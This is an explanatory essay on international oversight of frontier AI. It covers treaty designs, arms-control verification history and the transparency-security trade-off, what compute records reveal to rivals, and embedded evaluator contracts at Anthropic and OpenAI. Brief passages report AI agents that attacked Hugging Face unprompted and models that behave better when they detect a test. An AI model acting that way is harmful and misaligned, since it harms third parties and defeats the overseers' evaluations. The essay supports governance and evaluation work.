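Trager and colleagues' design borrows from the bodies that set standards for civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. Foreign inspectors would not normally need to enter a lab, which should reduce leaks of secrets. Members of a treaty often fail to punish a violator because each hopes that others will do it. Under this design, a state that did not enforce the trade rules could lose its own certificate, so members could avoid enforcement only by coordinating.

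The threat would work well against a small state that needs foreign markets. It is hard to take seriously against the United States, because carrying it out would mean members giving up most of the leading models and much software written with them. The design also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move its most dangerous project into the military, where the organisation would have no authority over it.

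Belfield's plan relies on denying advanced chips to states outside the system. This should be easier than denying them nuclear equipment, because many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The agency would grow in stages, from testing models to monitoring national rules and then to trial inspections of data centres. The plan assumes that the best models will go on needing enormous amounts of computing, and Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms changed that.

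Copying the IAEA more closely would also leave an AI agency unable to punish the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. Trager and colleagues note that the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, which may or may not act, and the United States and China can both veto the council's decisions.

The draft agreement is much stricter. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms could make a limit on computing ineffective.

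Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, industry and financial markets would suffer, and some new routes to authoritarian rule would open. They accept these harms because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who put the chance at 0.1 percent could agree with all of their analysis of verification and still reject the treaty.

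All three designs need both the United States and China to join. Other states cannot cut either off from chips and markets without enormous cost, and nobody could safely disrupt a data centre in a nuclear-armed country that refused to join.

### Costs that come with more governments

Bargaining between governments takes time. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of their proposed organisation within six months of a summit and leave the standards for later. Belfield thought the institutions might take years or decades to build. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. That crisis could be the catastrophe that early oversight was meant to prevent.

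Common standards also tend to be weak. Suppose five states would accept rules of strictness 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2 on a ten-point scale. If all five have to agree, the standard is 2. If the most reluctant state stays out, the others can agree on 4, and if two stay out, the remaining three can agree on 7. Each gain in strictness comes from leaving someone out, and the states that stay out may be the ones whose labs most need inspecting. A weak common standard does less harm if members can add stricter rules at home, although domestic labs will then complain that foreign rivals have it easier. (A common standard can also save labs money, if one test satisfies several governments.)

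Inspections can become political. A government might press for a harsh report on a rival's lab, delay a report on its own, or use inspections to obtain the labs' technology. Trager and colleagues mention this last danger specifically. They propose a board that includes technical experts, civil society, and states with and without leading labs. Such a broad board makes it harder for one state to control the inspectors, but it also gives more states a chance to obstruct them.

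Scher and colleagues would instead have few decision-makers, starting with the United States and China, so that the council could respond quickly as the technology changed. Two governments would then decide which models and kinds of research the rest of the world could pursue, and could use that power to protect their own companies. The council could add members later, but the founders would have little reason to share control. Sharing power more widely would also slow the council's decisions, and no design avoids that tradeoff.

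Finally, outsiders to an agreement may move ahead. Scher and colleagues thought that a US–China agreement without global enforcement would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement might therefore allow more time for safety research but be unable to contain the technology permanently.

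### Koonin's scepticism and the lawyers' replies

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, thinks comprehensive treaties of this sort will fail. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former Under Secretary for Science in the US Department of Energy, gives three reasons. Nuclear inspectors can look for reactors and enriched uranium, but a model is software that anyone can copy in seconds, and a data centre used to train models looks like one used to forecast the weather. States comply with treaties only while the burden is light, as they did with limits on greenhouse gases. And AI has too many beneficiaries, from oncologists to farmers, for any government to hold it back for long.

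Koonin adds that a treaty would bind the wrong countries, because democracies would comply visibly while authoritarian states could cheat in private. Koonin calls regulation that slows only the West "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

Several international lawyers disagree. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that limits on developing and deploying frontier models can be verified and independently audited. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, see the technology companies' own warnings as a reason for urgent international legal work. An article on the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog argues for an intergovernmental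 organisation because people in Nairobi can, within seconds, use a model trained in Silicon Valley.

The argument from borders shows why an agreement would be useful, but Koonin asks whether states would keep it. Martin and Kelly address that question more directly by comparing the incentives states face. Cutting greenhouse gases is close to a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that pollutes still benefits from other countries' cuts. By contrast, a country that builds an uncontrollable AI system would be among the first harmed by it, so it has a selfish reason for restraint, but only if its leaders believe the danger is real.

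Koonin writes that a credit card and a cloud account are enough to build a capable system. As an objection to verification, this is right about small models but much less convincing about the largest ones. Belfield estimated that the biggest training run in 2030 might need a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Nobody could hide that from satellites, but satellites can't show what the chips are computing, so inspectors would have to go inside. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work in the labs and watch for forbidden activity. The proposal needs no new technology, but it requires each government to trust foreigners with extraordinary access.

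Koonin does support narrow agreements, such as bans on using AI to design biological weapons or to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance*, a legal essay, also favours targeted regimes over a comprehensive one, using armed conflict as its example. Narrow bans are easier to sign because they threaten few legitimate uses, but they may be harder to check, because someone using a model to design a pathogen is harder for outsiders to detect than a 5-gigawatt data centre. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles, while other kinds of agreement look workable.

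### The case for national or allied oversight

Koonin proposes that the US government require labs to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a designated federal body confidential access to them. The government could begin without waiting for China, and US courts could back the inspectors.

A strict national regulator could prevent more harm than a weak international one. Suppose, for illustration, that American labs account for 60 percent of the risk of catastrophe, Chinese labs for 25 percent and everyone else for 15 percent. A US regulator that halved the risk from American labs would remove 30 percent of the total risk. An international body that cut the risk from both countries' labs by a quarter would remove about 21 percent. The national regulator would lose its advantage if Chinese labs responded to the American slowdown by racing and this added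 more than about nine percentage points to the risk.

The main objection is that national overseers may not be independent. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the US Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House wants American companies to stay ahead, so it has a motive to play down bad news about them, and outsiders can check little of what is reported informally. The request does not prove that anyone softened a finding.

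Unlike METR when it depends on a lab's invitation, a federal inspector could be independent of the labs but still answer to a president who wants them to win. International staff would answer to no single president, although the governments that appoint and pay them could also apply pressure. A simpler remedy may be for several friendly governments to test the same model separately and compare results. The White House could pressure CAISI, but it would have a much harder time pressuring British and Japanese testers as well.

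Belfield proposes the most extensive form of allied oversight, a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models at secure sites. This could end the race among Western labs, but it could equally convince China that it faced a hostile bloc. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase.

International oversight can build on national oversight. The organisation Trager and colleagues propose could certify a state only if that state had a competent regulator, and the agency Belfield proposes would monitor existing national rules. National inspectorates are therefore useful even to people who want a treaty. But if each country builds one around its own definitions and secrecy laws, a later agreement would be harder to reach.

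### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for control of frontier AI. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Singapore among the signatories. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, outside experts with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

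Two of the absentees have since started their own initiatives. On 9 November France and five other countries, including Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

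Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office set out the plan on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes all six large countries missing from the September statement, so it is a better forum for reaching them, but their presence also makes strict terms harder to agree.

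UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for a global AI framework within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He will not negotiate it himself, because he is stepping down after a decade in office. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues regard the choice of his successor as critical for the UN's role in AI (*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026).

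Direct talks between Washington and Beijing matter more than any of these texts, but they have produced little so far. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the two delegations at a May 2024 meeting in Geneva as mismatched. It also describes an understanding in which each side limited the role of AI for its own reasons, so they had to negotiate only when and how to announce it. Such agreements need no inspectors, but they commit each side only to what it would have done anyway. Who should attend future talks, and whether to discuss open models and chip exports, is still unsettled.

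A US–China hotline for AI incidents requires less trust than inspections do, because neither side has to open its labs or accept a common standard. It wouldn't stop a state from skipping safety checks, but it could prevent a misunderstanding. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese government network instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and American officials could have called to explain that no person had ordered it. But they couldn't have done so until OpenAI had traced the attack to its own models, which took at least a week, and told the government.

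## What inspections reveal to rival states

An agreement to limit what labs do, unlike a hotline, would probably need inspectors, and inspectors learn more than whether the host is complying. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre, for example, may also find out that the army rents the next floor.

Such losses count towards the disclosure cost, but the prospect of them can also keep rivals from reaching an agreement. A state that expects inspections to leave it dangerously exposed will refuse to sign, and the inspections then can't prevent the harms they were designed for.

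### A model of monitoring between rivals

States spent about 2.2 percent of the world's output on their armed forces in 2016. Two rivals who cut their spending equally could save money and stay as safe from each other as before, yet they rarely agree to do so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete because it doesn't explain why states don't end that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

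Their model has two states, A and B. In each round, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest secretly in arms, which costs money and may fail. If B refuses monitors, A can watch it only with spies and satellites. Under a deal, B doesn't arm and A gives it better terms than B could get otherwise. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends.

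Monitoring makes A more likely to catch B, so B has less reason to cheat. But it may also show A where B is weak, which would help A in a war or an arms race, so A has more reason to break the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency-security trade-off. A deal with inspectors is possible only if

least monitoring that deters B from cheating ≤ most monitoring that B can safely allow

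The right-hand side is the level above which A would rather exploit what it has learned than honour the deal.

In the earlier race example, each state gets 6 points if both accept checks, a state that cheats undetected gets 8, and a state that the other side catches in time gets 4. If A can also walk out and use what its inspectors have learned, it gets 4 points from the race that follows, plus the value of the information. If B keeps few other secrets near its labs, access complete enough to make detection certain would be worth 3 extra points to A, and partial access proportionately less. If B's labs share sites with military projects, complete access would be worth 5 extra points.

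| Chance of detecting cheating | B's points from cheating | A's points from walking out, few secrets nearby | A's points from walking out, many secrets nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.8 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 5.6 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| 70% | 5.2 | 6.1 | 7.5 |

The agreement holds if neither state can get more than 6 points by breaking it. When few secrets are nearby, it holds at any chance of detection between 50 and about 67 percent. When many secrets are nearby, B complies only if the chance of detection is at least 50 percent, and A stays only if it is at most 40 percent, so no level of inspection satisfies both.

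In the full model, the condition that deters B from cheating in secret is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given round, τ is the chance that A detects a failed attempt, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts the next round. S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. W is the value of a conflict to B once it has armed, and V is what B gets if the deal collapses. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. Better monitoring raises the left side by raising τ. To keep B safe, the deal must be worth at least as much in total as the two states could get by openly quitting it, which becomes harder as monitoring improves A's prospects in a conflict.

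If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. How much else inspectors must see to check compliance depends on what the deal limits and what is nearby. They can check a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons at a few large plants. But to check a ban on assembling that material into bombs, they might have to search military bases all over the country.

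Coe and Vaynman's main model lets only one state arm, but they show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can. The model also makes a stronger assumption, that each side knows how much the other stands to lose from inspections. Real governments often misjudge this.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

A state that obstructs inspectors may be hiding something other than a violation, such as how its leader is protected. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office had concealed the weapons programmes, but Saddam also lived in the palaces and the office guarded him. The United States was helping his opponents try to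 overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build in a yard that spies could watch, so the Washington and London naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have tracked what they were making. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. If France had learned of the shortage, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

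During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could count by satellite. The main exception was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles small enough to move around at night. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In later talks it proposed continuous access to a single factory, where a sensor would identify any banned missiles leaving the site but would not record the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership also changed its mind, concluding that its generals were resisting inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

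By Coe and Vaynman's count, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off is clearly important. But the INF case complicates the theory as well as supporting it. The Soviet Union had much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983, and the change was partly in how much its leaders thought those secrets mattered. A government may judge the danger of revealing secrets to be mild because it wants an agreement, which makes it hard to tell in advance whether the trade-off will prevent a deal.

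### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s, seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted a nuclear test ban to include visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three visits a year, compared with the 20 that the United States suggested, according to Time's chronology of the talks. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew the offer and complained that the West wanted to send "NATO spies".

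The Soviets had renewed their offer by late 1962. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, explained that the United States had also changed its position, reducing the number of visits it sought from 12–20 to 8–10. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had apparently understood an American negotiator to be offering two to four. Kennedy was willing to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site, and conceded that a tremor might occur near a secret defence installation.

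By February 1963 the American figure was seven. In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". In their letter, preserved in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), they raised the idea of spreading a quota over several years. They also wrote that Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of visits before the procedures, while the West wanted the reverse.

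In July Khrushchev withdrew the offer altogether. Harriman, the chief American negotiator, reported their conversation to Washington in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

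Three weeks later the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they did not think they needed inspectors. They left underground testing legal. The model would predict this, though the fear of spies may not explain all of it. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes Harriman's theory that Khrushchev wanted a treaty chiefly to isolate China. A treaty without inspections could do that just as well.

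### Why microbes are harder to inspect than missile silos

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies to find out which ones states had managed to control. They rated each on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and they see more information unrelated to the inspection when the technology is widely used.

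| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements face few obstacles | Warships, tanks: agreements rely on spies and satellites, or on restricted inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Production of nuclear material: agreements need intrusive inspections, and states accept them | Biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons: agreements fail or have no means of verification |

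Long-range missiles were once hard to recognise. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, in large part because the Soviet Union launched satellites and warheads with the same rockets from the same sites. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres, and the Americans had stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this change, while Vaynman and Volpe think the rockets had become easier to tell apart. Either way, each side could now count the other's missiles without entering its territory.

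Satellites cannot show whether a site is making biological weapons. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An inspector has to go inside and perhaps take samples, and the building may contain strains and production methods that a company has spent years developing.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Governments negotiated a protocol to add one, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Daley attributes the failure to disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research on biological weapons, and export controls. Confidentiality was a hard problem because a sample that could show a fermenter held no weapon might also show a competitor how a drug company grew its product. Rules strict enough to protect the company could leave inspectors unable to rule out a weapon.

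Trade secrets alone need not prevent an agreement, however. Chemical companies had many, and pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, but governments still concluded the treaty. Few military units used chemical weapons, so inspections threatened companies' secrets more than military ones.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same category as biotechnology and cyber weapons. They recommend that states regulate how others use AI instead of what they possess, but acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That is a poor remedy for a tail risk. However, their forecast is about military applications of AI, where the evidence is hidden in software. A limit on the largest training runs would apply to buildings full of chips, which are much easier to find.

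### How much verification states have accepted

Two analyses from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, both from a two-day workshop in April 2026, measured how much verification past agreements included. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, classifies 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 by type of oversight. Nearly 40 percent had none. Under the others, states consulted one another, reported on themselves or admitted independent inspectors. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

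An agreement without oversight is not necessarily weak, since the naval treaties worked for over a decade with only spies to monitor compliance. Which agreements count as having oversight is also debatable. Wan, Tefera and colleagues list the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) among the achievements of independent inspection, whereas Coe and Vaynman say satellites made the first SALT agreement possible.

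*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues) examined whether states verify more when the weapons are more dangerous. It scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including how deep the inspectors' access went and whether inspections happened automatically. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, while START I, a nuclear treaty between the superpowers, scored 59. The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over one another's territory, scored 36, above the average for high-risk weapons.

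The weights are subjective, and some scores look odd. The Antarctic Treaty scored only 17, although it lets observers visit any station on the continent at any time. But the gap between START I and the Biological Weapons Convention is too wide for the weights alone to explain. Wan, Miars and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to politics. The highest scores mostly went to treaties between two states that could each demand the same access from the other, while agreements among many states were weaker even for equally dangerous weapons. If AI follows this pattern, its danger alone will not persuade governments to admit inspectors, and a deal between the United States and China could be stricter than a global one.

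### What data-centre records prove and reveal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of large-scale computing into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a lab's declared computing is what the lab claims, and that there is no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. Some of the records a data centre could hand over help with these tasks more than others.

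Suppose an agreement requires special approval for any training run above 5 × 10^26 operations, and a lab has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Over 90 days the chips could perform at most 7.8 × 10^26 operations, so the number of chips alone can't show that the lab stayed below the threshold. If utilisation records show that the chips averaged 40 percent of their maximum speed, they performed 3.1 × 10^26 operations in total, and no run on those chips during the 90 days can have crossed the threshold.

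A rival whose engineers get only 30 percent of peak performance from similar chips would also learn from the 40 percent figure that better software could give it a third more computing from the chips it already has.

| Record | What it helps to prove | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | The most computing that the site could have done | How much computing the state could turn to military use in a crisis |
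| Utilisation | How much computing the site actually did | How efficient the lab's software is, how often its equipment fails, and how much capacity it has to spare |
| Training records | What the computing was for, how large the model is and how much data the lab used | How the lab divides its effort between model size, data and stages of training |

If utilisation had been 80 percent, the total would have exceeded the threshold, and inspectors would have needed training records to tell whether the lab had done one large run or several small ones. Those records come closest to revealing the research methods that labs guard most carefully. They also cover only the sites that produce them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes secure devices to generate such records, but acknowledges that the records would reveal nothing about data centres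 without the devices.

Measurements taken outside the chips reveal less than measurements taken inside them, but they are also weaker evidence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) analyses a verifier who checks little besides a data centre's power consumption. Such a verifier could miss some undeclared computing. Repeating the declared work on separate hardware can reduce how much is missed, but somebody then has to supply that work, including its code and data.

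Daley worries about what a rival could infer by combining records over months. A series of bare compliance reports might reveal how often a lab runs big experiments. Together with satellite images, job advertisements and shipments of parts, the reports might show when the lab's next model is due. The rival can also store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI.

Governments could reduce some of this exposure by choosing sites carefully. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from military installations and other data centres, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. In the model, this would move a state from the last column of the points table to the one before it. Separation does not help when the evidence of compliance is itself the secret. Jane Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*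 (2021) gives the example of a treaty that requires a state to reveal where its bases are, which also gives its rival a list of targets. A chip count will be the same kind of secret if computing capacity becomes a measure of military power.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that, with enough preparation, the fear of exposing data and software would be no worse than fears that nuclear powers learned to manage, but much of that preparation is unfinished. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still expected that determined states could circumvent technical verification methods until researchers had made substantial progress, although whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could begin sooner.

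### Whether fear of spying must feed on itself

Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a compute threshold before it began. Neither would have to stop, but each would get a warning of what the other was doing. Even this modest bargain could unravel:

1. A state that fears spying restricts the data it hands over.
2. The other state becomes less sure that its rival is complying.
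3. Opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

Better technology may not help, because a tool that is better at spotting a hidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from the records. Vaynman reaches a similar conclusion about using AI for monitoring. The inspected state can limit where a camera points, but it can't easily check what a rival will infer by running an algorithm on the pictures.

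Opponents can also base their doubts on real technical possibilities. In the test-ban debate, they correctly pointed out that a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity would make a much weaker tremor, though nobody knew how practical it would be to dig such a cavity in secret. A critic of an AI agreement could likewise point out that a training run might be spread over many small sites, and demand that inspectors be able to detect it.

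Whether the cycle runs out of control depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose a state first withholds 10 records, and the demands that follow lead it to withhold half as many additional records in each round as in the one before (5, then 2.5, and so on). The total never passes 20, and the two sides can settle. If the state instead withholds 20 percent more in each round than in the one before, the total grows until the agreement fails. Daley gives good reasons to think the steps are connected, but not that the reactions are strong enough to make the total keep growing in this way.

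Iraq fits Daley's description well, since the United States kept demanding more access and Iraq kept resisting. The test-ban talks don't fit it, because the West lowered its demand from about 20 inspections to seven even though the Soviet Union never offered more than three. Those talks failed when Khrushchev withdrew his offer. In the INF talks, the Americans asked for less access than before and got a treaty.

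In both the INF talks and the missile agreements of the 1970s, the superpowers found evidence whose value as assurance outweighed what it exposed. Daley also thinks the cycle can be avoided, and proposes that American and Chinese experts jointly test what monitoring systems detect and what they leak before either government commits to a position. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent when it developed and tested methods that governments later adopted for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its work took two decades, and Daley doubts that governments will have nearly that long with AI.

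## What labs must show inspectors, and how to show less

A lab that admits inspectors risks exposing its own secrets and any its government keeps nearby. The harm from a leak depends on what information gets out and who obtains it.

| What a lab could lose | Who could exploit it | Why an inspector might ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Rival labs, which could build a similar model sooner | To judge whether training rewarded dangerous behaviour |
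| Model weights | Anyone with enough chips to run the model, including people who would strip out its safeguards | To test the model freely and study its internal workings |
| Customer data | Blackmailers, or the customers' competitors | To see how the model behaves in real use |
| Product plans | Competitors and stock-market traders | To know which models are coming and when to test them |
| Unpatched weaknesses | Hackers | To check whether the safeguards work |

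Delaying publication protects product plans and weaknesses, because a plan is worth little to a rival once the product is on sale, and a weakness stops being dangerous once the lab has fixed it. Delay doesn't help with stolen weights, because someone can go on using them for cyberattacks for years, even after better models have reduced their commercial value. But inspectors rarely need their own copy of the weights, since they can run their tests on the lab's computers. Training methods are harder to protect, because an inspector who has understood a method still knows it after the inspection.

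### Inspectors, governments and the public

Inspectors can lose a lab's secrets, because spies can target an evaluator that keeps the lab's files instead of breaking into the lab itself. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes it lost no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

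Governments are probably better than small nonprofits at guarding secrets, but they also have more uses for them. Officials might pass a training method to a military programme or to a company they favour. The more governments take part, the more copies there are to steal. If each government that keeps a copy has an independent 2 percent chance of losing it each year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of five governments loses its copy in a year is almost 10 percent. Having several friendly governments test the same model would protect the results from political pressure but make leaks more likely, unless the testers worked on the lab's computers and took home only their results.

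A lab can't take back what it makes public, and its rivals will read it too. But outsiders can check an evaluator's reasoning only if they can see the evidence. Cotra argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement, so evaluators should publish evidence about risk as well as verdicts.

Anthropic's August risk report shows what can be lost between the private version and the public one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was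 consistent with these figures, but it suggested a wider margin below two than Anthropic believed it had. Anthropic could probably have told the public how uncertain it was without helping a rival train a model.

### The contracts of late 2026

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, because the behaviour arose earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the lab is using it, and it may behave better when it detects a test. The danger may also lie in the lab's procedures, which testers can't learn about by questioning the model.

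Anthropic was the first of the two companies to bring in embedded evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR employees can publish without an Anthropic veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they work on company equipment and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

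In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks from early December, on terms published in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews each arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

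| Evaluator and lab | What the evaluators can see | What the lab can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, with access close to an employee's | Sensitive details, but not the report as a whole |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information |
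| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and records of suspicious behaviour; approved staff | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions; what staff say, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and their raw reasoning; selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
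| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Confidential information |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the principles OpenAI proposed in September also included time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers already follow a similar practice, telling a company about a flaw and waiting for a fixed period before they publish. Such a delay does the public little harm if it has an end date, but without one a lab could use it to block publication.

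In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors at OpenAI seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

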